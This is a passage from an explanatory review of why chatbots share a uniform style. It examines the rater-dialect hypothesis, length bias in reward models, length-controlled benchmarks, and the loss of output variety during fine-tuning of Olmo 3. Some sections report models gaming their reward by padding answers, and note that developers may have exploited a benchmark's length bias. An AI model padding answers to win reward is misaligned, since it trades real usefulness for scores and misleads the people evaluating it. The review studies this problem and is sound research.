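The result is also less certain than it looks. The main statistical test treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, although they came from 213 people and covered only 30 pairs of texts. A second analysis accounted for this, but it tested whether the share preferring the word-heavy version differed from zero, when it should have tested whether it differed from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the observed share only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

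Participants did not prefer every word that post-training had made more common. When the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, 46.6% chose that version, while 54.5% chose the word-heavy version in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this after seeing the data and suspect that "nuanced" stood out as machine-written.

The study had no British or American comparison group, so even a much clearer result couldn't show that dialect was responsible. American readers might also choose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't separate dialect from age, location or the nature of the task. Age is a plausible alternative, since the raters tend to be young and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. To test the effect of dialect, researchers would have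 to show the same pairs to people of similar age and education in Nigeria, Kenya, Britain and the United States, under the same time pressure.

### How much a small preference could grow

Reward maximization could amplify this slight preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of

ln(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096.

The ratio formula implies that optimal training multiplies the odds of a word-heavy abstract by e^(0.096/β), which is about 2.6 at β = 0.1 and 6.8 at β = 0.05. OpenAI used β = 0.02 for InstructGPT, which would give a factor of about 120.

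Suppose a model wrote the word-heavy version 10% of the time before this training. Afterwards it would write that version about 22% of the time at β = 0.1, 43% at β = 0.05 and 93% at β = 0.02.

The calculation applies to whole abstracts that differ in several words, so the effect on any one word should usually be smaller. "Underscore" became 29 times as common between the two versions of Llama, more than this preference could explain at β = 0.1 or 0.05. Uncertainty about the preference matters even more. If the true share is 50%, there is no preference to amplify. If it is 54.5%, as in the pairs without "nuanced", the factor would be about 6 at β = 0.1 and 37 at β = 0.05. The mechanism is plausible, but we don't know the preference precisely enough to say how much of the overuse it explains.

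### Before and after Nigerians lost access

Chooi's study is the most direct test of whether Nigerian workers influenced a chatbot's style. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, the Scale AI platform that Musau describes. Meta released Llama 2 before this change, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerians helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training should have moved only Llama 2 toward Nigerian English.

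Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer two standard sets of prompts and counted every pair of adjacent words in their answers. He then compared these counts with collections of Nigerian and American writing, using the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, the distance is

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = √(½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)),

where KL is the divergence used in the RLHF penalty. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if two texts use every word pair equally often and 1 if they have no word pairs in common. Subtracting a model's distance from the Nigerian texts from its distance from the American ones gives its relative closeness to Nigerian English.

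| Model | Distance from Nigerian texts | Distance from American texts | Relative closeness to Nigerian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The base models were equally close to Nigerian English. After post-training, the measure rose by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and fell by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts.

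Both changes are tiny, and Chooi's description of Llama 2 as moving toward Nigerian English is misleading. Post-training moved both models away from the Nigerian texts. Llama 2 counts as closer to Nigerian English only because it moved even further from the American texts. Chooi gives no margin of error, and the distances also depend on how much text each model produced. A smaller sample misses more of the rare word pairs, and the sample from Llama 2's chat version was 13% smaller than its base version's.

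Among the word pairs that contributed most to the result, Llama 2's chat version and the Nigerian texts both favored "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1's instruct version and the American texts favored "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects the uncontracted forms with Nigerian schooling, in which formal English is a sign of education. If all post-training made models formal, Llama 3.1 should have avoided contractions as well.

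But the same lists suggest that the two collections contain different kinds of writing. The Nigerian side includes "such as" and "should be", which are common in explanatory prose, while the American side includes "I was" and "and then", which are common in stories. Chooi acknowledges that a difference in genre might explain the result. Llama 2 may have moved toward explanatory writing in general rather than toward Nigerian English.

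It's also unclear whether Nigerians trained one model and not the other. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI, since many AI companies did and Meta later bought 49% of the company. Even if he is right, earlier Nigerian judgments could have influenced Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round of post-training, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data available at the time. Meta also used longer prompts and answers than for Llama 2, and its own models wrote some of the SFT examples. Any of these changes could have affected the use of contractions.

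The counts of "delve" don't favor Hern's explanation either. The word appeared in 7 word pairs from Llama 2's chat version and in 12 from Llama 3.1's instruct version, which came out after Nigerians had lost access. Each base model had only one or two. Chooi rightly considers these numbers too small to support a conclusion.

### What ChatGPT does with Nigerian and Kenyan English

If raters had taught ChatGPT their dialect, some of that dialect's grammar might appear in its answers. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, found almost none. They gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and asked it to reply. For each variety, they counted ten distinctive features, mostly of grammar and vocabulary, in the messages and the replies.

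GPT-3.5's replies contained 78% as many features of standard American English as the messages they answered, and 72% as many features of standard British English. The figure was only 13% for Nigerian English and 10% for Kenyan English. For instance, 19 Kenyan messages left out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay", but only one reply did. GPT-3.5 never used a feature of Nigerian, Kenyan or any other nonstandard variety that the message didn't contain.

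The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because many of the American features, such as the "-s" in "that helps", are ordinary grammar that any reply in standard English would use. Still, it's strong evidence against the broad claim that ChatGPT writes African English.

Spelling is also evidence against the influence of African raters. GPT-3.5's replies used American spelling more often than the messages it was answering did, for every variety of English tested. A chatbot that had picked up the habits of Nigerian or Kenyan raters might instead write "colour" and "organise", because schools in both countries inherited British conventions. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that American forms outnumbered British ones in all 21 public post-training datasets they examined. In the data for preferences, reward models and safety, 81% of the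 forms were American.

A preference for "delve" could survive even though these features didn't. Developers can easily tell raters to require American spelling and standard grammar, and raters may regard informal dialect as wrong in a chatbot's answer. "Delve" is standard English everywhere, so no such rule would remove it. Fleisig and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with the narrower claim that raters rewarded the formal English they had learned at school.

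Post-training can also make a model's English more standard without African raters. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through their training stages and measured how far the models adapted to a user's English. A score of 0 meant no adaptation, and 1 meant that the replies differed as much as the requests did. In one 7-billion-parameter model, adaptation to British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO, and adaptation to informal English almost disappeared.

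Tülu 3, whose preference labels came from GPT-4o, showed the same decline. Models still adapted to formal requests at every stage, so some formality can persist whoever the raters are. However, the five commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested partly answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with scores from 0.116 to 0.502.

### What the raters' English could explain

"Delve" has become less common in chatbot prose. Juzek and Ward found that GPT-4o-mini used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from 183 for ChatGPT-3.5, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. *Beyond Via* (2026) also reports that newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate".

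Published papers show a similar change. In journals from the publisher MDPI, *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found "delve" in 0.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 0.1% in 2025, while the share with "underscore" rose from 1.6% to 2.5%. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) found that "delve" declined after mid-2024 while "underscore" kept rising. Some of the decline of "delve" in papers may come from authors deleting it to avoid suspicion, but that does not explain the change in the models' own output.

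People's dialects don't change this quickly. Developers could have hired different raters, told them to avoid "delve" or removed the word from training data, but nobody outside the companies knows which. Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that the most valuable training platforms now exclude Nigerians. Chatbots' prose is still recognizable, so Nigerian raters' current judgments can't be keeping it that way, though newer models might have inherited habits from older ones.

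The raters' English could explain at most part of the style that chatbots share, namely the formal vocabulary and perhaps the scarcity of contractions in some models. Since many developers hired raters through the same few data vendors, it could also help explain why their chatbots favored the same words. It poorly explains habits that appear across languages, such as the overuse of "not X but Y" in Mandarin. The evidence that raters prefer formal words is better than the evidence that African English is the source, but even that preference was barely measurable in the best experiment.

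The loss of variety needs another explanation. Speakers of any dialect have many ways to express an idea, and nothing in Nigerian or Kenyan English would make a rater prefer describing time as a river to describing it as a thief.

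## Length bias: when longer answers win

*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. A longer answer often covers more, so a rater in a hurry may treat length as a sign of care. This bias could explain why chatbots add words without adding much information, for example by restating the question, hedging, listing minor points and closing with a summary. Length is much easier to measure than dialect or familiarity.

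The bias starts with the raters' labels. If raters choose the longer answer somewhat more than half the time, the reward model learns that length predicts winning, and it may score longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing. Padding then becomes an easy way to earn reward, since a chatbot can add a summary without any new facts.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its true quality plus half a point for every 100 words. It scores a short answer and a padded version, which is slightly worse because its main point is harder to find.

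| Answer | Words | True quality | Credit for length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Padded | 200 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The padded answer scores 0.3 higher. If the reference model writes both equally often, the optimal chatbot at β = 0.1 gives the padded answer e^3, or about 20, times as often as the short one. Without the credit for length, it would give the short answer about 55 times as often as the padded one. Further padding raises the score as long as 100 more words reduce the quality by less than half a point.

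### Rewarding length alone

Researchers noticed early that RLHF makes answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people judged answers to general questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical forums. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers to each prompt, and the one it was instructed to make unhelpful was labeled worse.

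The researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group. If RLHF had improved the content, the new answers should have scored higher than old ones of the same length. They also trained models with a reward based only on length. This reward, 1 − |*n*/*L* − 1|, where *n* is the answer's length and *L* is a target length, was highest when the answer reached the target.

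| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward | Win rate of longest of eight SFT answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training with a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. Performance was measured by win rate against the SFT model, with a panel of OpenAI models as judges.

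The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the estimate rose to 15%. The figure for Stack may also be higher because its answers had little room to get longer.

The judges may have had a length bias of their own, but they didn't choose answers on length alone. On WebGPT, the model rewarded only for length won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers won 48% with an average of 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged crude ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the model learned to write more descriptively. If so, rewarding only length can also change a chatbot's style.

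One of the paper's examples is a question about why adults don't roll out of bed. Before RLHF, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote seven, adding discomfort, safety concerns and medical conditions, linked by "Additionally", "Finally" and "It should also be noted". It concluded that the reason was mostly choice and comfort, which hardly fits the opening explanation. Longer answers weren't always worse, though. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before RLHF. Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then explained at length why the other options were wrong.

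The reward models amplified a modest imbalance in the labels. In WebGPT, the labels favored the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and were confident mainly where length predicted the label. When the models were confidently wrong, they usually favored the longer answer. A reward model that can't reliably separate better answers from worse ones may rely on length because it is easy to detect.

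DPO also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, so this can happen without a separate reward model. The effect does depend on what labelers prefer. A reward model trained on judgments of harmlessness gave shorter answers slightly higher scores, and RLHF with that model didn't increase length.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

A correlation with length is hard to interpret because long answers often contain more useful information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature of an answer at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature.

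For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it to strengthen one feature, such as length, while changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots judged the same pairs.

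People chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. The models therefore didn't prefer jargon overall, but they chose it more than twice as often as people did. People's dislike of jargon was also far clearer than any preference about overused words in Juzek and Ward's experiments.

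The reward models chose the more structured version, typically a list, 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The commercial chatbots chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models were close to that rate. Three of the researchers served as the human judges for vagueness, because the questions required expertise, and they chose vague answers much less often than the models did.

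These pairs isolate padding, so the result for length does not necessarily contradict the idea that raters like long answers. In an ordinary preference pair, the longer answer may really be more complete. Raters can reasonably prefer completeness, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to favor length instead. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short, which suggests that raters can also penalize brevity too heavily.

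The reward models could have learned some of these habits from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that adding a small amount of biased data, less than 1%, can produce a significant bias toward a format.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to rejected answers, then trained the models to prefer the original chosen answer. For length, they used 1,000 such pairs. After correction for length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the version with jargon about 23% of the time, down from 47.5%. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

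Agreement with people improved less clearly. Correcting the length bias alone reduced the reward models' rate of disagreement with the human majority by 3.4 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11. The improvements for jargon and vagueness were larger and statistically significant. The study tested only the reward models, so it is unknown whether a chatbot trained with the corrected ones would write better prose.

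### Controlling for length in evaluation

Developers also use automatic benchmarks to compare chatbots, and a benchmark that favors long answers gives them a reason to keep training methods that produce padding. AlpacaEval, for example, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could distort the result. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 22.9%, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

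Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(*M* + φ tanh(Δ/σ) + *I*).

Here logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns a score into a probability. *M* is the difference in quality between the two models, and *I* adjusts for how hard each instruction is. Δ is the difference in length, σ is its standard deviation and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

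With this correction, the concise version scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that dropped furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the bias, deliberately or not.

Voters on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, may also favor long answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's rankings. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit increase in the normalized length difference multiplied the odds of winning a vote by about 1.28. Without length in the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of their apparent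 appeal may come from the length of the answers that contain them.

The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. If better answers also tend to be longer, controlling for length removes some real quality along with the padding. The site later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

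### Controlling for length in training

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop RLHF from lengthening answers, including a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty on length. Most made answers shorter than ordinary RLHF did, but still longer than before RLHF, and some runs failed to improve the reward.

Balancing the preference data, so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, had mixed results. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens, which were shorter than the SFT model's and beat those from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly fell.

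Later methods also change the training objective. *SimPO* (2024) is a variant of DPO that uses an answer's average log-probability per token, which removes one advantage of long answers. Models trained with it still wrote answers up to 26% longer than DPO's in some tests. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that a length penalty shortened answers only a little, and that keeping the mix of preferred features close to that in the human data worked better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that one earlier correction mainly shifted the reward model's preference from very long answers to medium-length ones.

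A model trained without a reward for length can still learn other shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference pairs that, like some of Olmo 3's, combine answers from two different models. In some of these datasets, the answers differ so much in length that a model can learn to distinguish them by length alone. Adjusting for length reduced this problem, but habits such as bold text and heading marks still revealed which model wrote each answer.

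Not all reward models favor longer answers now. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on mathematics problems. An older model picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One of them picked it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy. Penalizing length could make such a model's errors worse.

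Some excess length comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data rather than preferences, so correcting a reward model wouldn't remove its cause. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding long reasoning traces to the SFT data improved scores on science and mathematics but made the chatbot ramble, with internal monologues and frequent backtracking.

### Do current models still pad?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 chatbots 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as simple factual questions, requests for one line of code and messages too unclear to answer. The researchers wrote a minimal sufficient reply to each prompt and counted how many more characters the chatbots used, excluding formatting marks and hidden reasoning.

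GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model, with an index of 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 had an index of 87 and still ranked ninth. When both were asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with one word, while DeepSeek-V3.2 added a bulleted list of facts about Jupiter and a closing sentence that named Jupiter again.

Excess length rose slightly with release date, but the correlation was 0.21 among 57 models, which could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that padding hasn't disappeared as models have become more capable. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for models without a separate reasoning stage. Those questions may need more working than a chat does, so the growth may not all be padding.

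*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models often write more than they need to. Its method makes a model more likely to stop as its answer grows, provided the answer is structurally complete. The shortened answers scored 8.04 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.42 for the full answers and 6.46 for answers simply cut off at the same length, which suggests that much of the omitted text contributed little.

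Length bias is a good explanation for part of the style that chatbots share. Different companies' raters and model judges can all score longer answers as more thorough even when they aren't, which would push their chatbots toward the same lists and summaries in any language.

### Would shorter answers be more varied?

There appears to be no study that removes length bias from training and then measures whether the chatbot gives a wider range of answers. The ratio formula gives a reason to expect little change. If a reward model scores an answer as its quality *q* plus *c* points per word, then for answers *a* and *b* with *n*_*a* and *n*_*b* words,

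*G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*) = (π₀(*a*) / π₀(*b*)) × e^((*q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*))/β) × e^(*c*(*n*_*a* − *n*_*b*)/β).

The last factor contains the whole length bias, and it equals 1 when the answers are equally long. Setting *c* to zero would make short answers more common, but it wouldn't change how often the chatbot chose a river over a thief in answers of the same length. It could affect the choice of idea only if some ideas usually took more words. An unusual metaphor may need more explanation than a familiar one, and if so, the length bias would have made the unusual one more common.

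Testing this is difficult because many measures of variety depend on length. One common measure, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, falls as the text grows because words such as "the" keep recurring. By this measure, a chatbot would seem more varied if its answers got shorter, even if it still compared time to a river in every one. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that such scores can't be meaningfully compared across texts of different lengths.

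*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. The study compared the base and post-trained versions of three models, sampling 100 outputs for each of 400 prompts. With length and average unpredictability per token held constant statistically, the post-trained versions' outputs were still less varied in meaning, so their greater length doesn't account for the whole difference. But the study compared finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers corrected the reward.

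Other researchers have increased variety while controlling length. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues had small models write five-sentence stories and then redraft them to be less repetitive. They kept 3,000 pairs in which the redraft was more varied, scored higher for quality and was within five words of the original's length. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer the redrafts. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for 100 fictional people, training raised the share of distinct home cities from 33% to 42% and of distinct occupations from 41% to 49%. For Olmo-2-7B, the share of distinct occupations also rose, but the share of distinct cities fell from 31% to 27%.

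Similarly, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewarded variety directly and added a length penalty because training otherwise tended to shorten the stories. Variety still increased when length was held roughly constant. In both cases the gain came from a reward or label that favored variety, and correcting for length doesn't add one.

Researchers could test the effect of length bias directly by training two copies of a chatbot, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model corrected for length, and counting the different ideas in their answers to the same open questions. The corrected copy might even give fewer ideas. Chatbots often list rarer metaphors for time alongside the common one of a river, and a chatbot that learned to give only one metaphor would probably give the river.

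## Who wrote the example answers: three versions of Olmo 3

Even if a developer removed every bias from the reward, reward training would still start with a model that had learned to imitate example answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to give each answer as often as it appears in the examples, so the range of the model's writing depends on who wrote the examples and how much those writers differed.

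### Forty contractors and one brief

About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, and the same team ranked answers and evaluated the finished models. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, an average of roughly 325 per person. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time.

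The researchers influenced the writing from the start. They graded applicants' answers to a few sensitive prompts from 1 to 7 and generally required an average of about 6 for hiring. They then trained the new contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The published instructions are for the final evaluations, not for writing demonstrations, but they give an idea of what the researchers liked. Answers were supposed to be clear and not ramble or repeat the question. In borderline cases, contractors were to pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

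These conditions could give a model a house voice, much as a magazine's editors can make many writers sound alike. The small number of writers wouldn't do this by itself, because a model trained on answers from forty people with different styles would learn to vary. A shared brief and shared editors reduce that variation before training begins. But OpenAI didn't measure how similar the contractors' answers were, so the house voice is only a plausible guess.

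The InstructGPT researchers did link one habit, hedging, to their instructions. When they asked the model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed unpredictable factors and several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would probably just explode. They suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Instructions to demonstration writers could have the same effect more directly, since the model would copy the hedges instead of learning them through a reward.

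### A model wrongly blamed on RLHF

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as janus, also opens with an example of hedging. When janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, often giving each successive word a probability above 99%. In one test, janus replaced the second sentence of the reply with a strange remark about shadows, and the model still reached the same closing sentence, word for word.

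Text-davinci-002 was also poor at choosing random numbers. Asked for an integer between 0 and 100, the base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. With the same prompt, text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Typicality bias doesn't easily explain this, because it should have strengthened the preference for 42.

janus first suspected that the model had overfitted to cautious answers about controversial questions in its fine-tuning data. That seemed unable to explain the random numbers, or the stories that kept ending the same way, so janus blamed RLHF and put it in the post's title. But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus corrects the mistake and recalls discussing the model's behavior with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting.

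According to a commenter on the correction, OpenAI later disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. A model can therefore lose much of its variety without any reinforcement learning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up post based on early experiments, reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output than base models.

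The correction doesn't completely rule out RLHF as a cause. Another commenter had asked Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, which models wrote the top-rated answers. He replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with few or none from base models. If RLHF had narrowed the range of answers some of those earlier models gave, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the same narrowness by training on them.

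Choosing only top-rated answers also brings the raters' preferences into supervised training. As with tied rewards, removing poor answers raises the share of the most common good one, such as the river. A model trained to imitate the selected answers would learn that larger share, even though its training uses no reward.

### When chatbots write the demonstrations

The method behind text-davinci-002 was an intermediate step between demonstrations written by people and those written by chatbots. Today a developer can send millions of prompts to a finished model, called a teacher, and train a new model on the replies. One version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, a number that would have required each of OpenAI's 40 contractors to write about 57,500.

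The new model can copy the teacher's habits, including any that came from typicality bias or reward maximization. So even if we know that a model lost variety during SFT, we don't necessarily know what caused the loss.

### Three lines from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared three lines of models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They tested 13 models, including the versions produced by each stage of training.

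The *Think* line reasons at length before answering, and its SFT examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The *Instruct* line answers directly and was trained on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The six *RL-Zero* models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

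The researchers gave the models 15 tasks, which included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, removed any reasoning that came before the final answer, and measured variety in four ways:

- For wording, they counted distinct words and short word sequences, with an adjustment for length.
- For meaning, they used 1 minus the average cosine similarity between embeddings.
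- For logic, they had another model judge whether the answers implied or contradicted one another.
- For the effective number of different answers, they used the *Vendi score*, exp(−Σ_*i* λ_*i* log λ_*i*). Here the λ_*i* are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between answers, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16.

The next table uses the measure of meaning. Each change is a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

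| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when the loss happens. On their account, two teachers give such uniform answers that imitating them removes most of the variety immediately. Wider sources preserve more variety at first, but DPO then removes it, and the two lines end up at nearly the same level.

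The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly by staying close to the base model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judging model chose their stories over the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for Think's and Instruct's. The RL-Zero models received little or no reward for better stories, so their result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would preserve variety if a reward model scored prose.

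### Open-ended requests lose variety early in both lines

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Four of the 15 are most like the requests in studies of generic prose: general instructions, story prompts, questions about values, and difficult requests from real users. On these four, Think lost an average of 60% of the base model's variety at SFT, and Instruct lost 56%. On the difficult requests from real users, Instruct lost more than Think, 61% compared with 52%.

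The large differences are on other tasks. When the models predicted the output of short programs, SFT removed 60% of the variety in Think and 9% in Instruct. On a test of common misconceptions, it removed 66% in Think and 8% in Instruct. DPO's effect on Instruct followed the same pattern, removing 63% of the base model's variety in predicting program output and 53% in news summaries, but only 9% in stories and 2% in requests from real users.

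On open-ended requests, SFT accounts for nearly all of Think's final loss of variety and about four-fifths of Instruct's. The poems from Tülu 3 also lost most of their variety at SFT. The Instruct result weakens the argument for using a wider range of sources, because its demonstrations preserved little extra variety on the tasks where readers complain about sameness. However, the study names three teachers from OpenAI, so the sources may have been less varied than their number suggests.

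### The same stories in richer words

Variety of wording and variety of meaning moved in opposite directions on open-ended tasks. For story prompts, Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Instruct's figures were almost the same.

A model can produce this pattern by telling a similar story each time with different details and phrasing. The chatbots that compare time to a river do this on a smaller scale, repeating the same metaphor in different sentences. A reader who sees only one answer can't detect the problem, and the rich vocabulary may even make the model seem inventive.

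The rise in the wording score may not mean that the stories differ more from one another, because the measure also counts distinct words within each story. Base models sometimes repeat themselves, which would lower their score even if every story had a different plot. On one set of news summaries, however, the wording score fell from 0.67 to 0.59 for Think and 0.48 for Instruct.

The measure of logic showed less narrowing than the measure of meaning. Stories by Think and Instruct still contradicted one another more than they agreed, and so did Think's answers to questions about values. That might mean Think expressed several points of view, but the researchers note that it might also mean the model was inconsistent. The measure is especially hard to interpret for stories, because it compares each sentence of one story with the sentence in the same position in another.

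### Removing wrong answers

Some loss of variety is an improvement, because the model gives fewer wrong answers. To separate this effect from a loss of good alternatives, the researchers used six tasks whose answers a program can check, and measured variety among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If the correct answers also became more alike, fewer wrong answers could not explain all of the lost variety.

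On the school mathematics problems, the base model's variety of meaning was 0.172 among all its answers and 0.135 among the correct ones. For the finished Think model, it was 0.051 and 0.050. Part of the drop came from removing errors, but Think's correct solutions were also much more alike than the base model's.

The paper reports that 83% of the total loss remained among correct answers on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. The scores published for the finished Think model imply higher shares on some tasks, such as 70% for the school mathematics problems and 65% for the first programming test, so the exact shares are uncertain.

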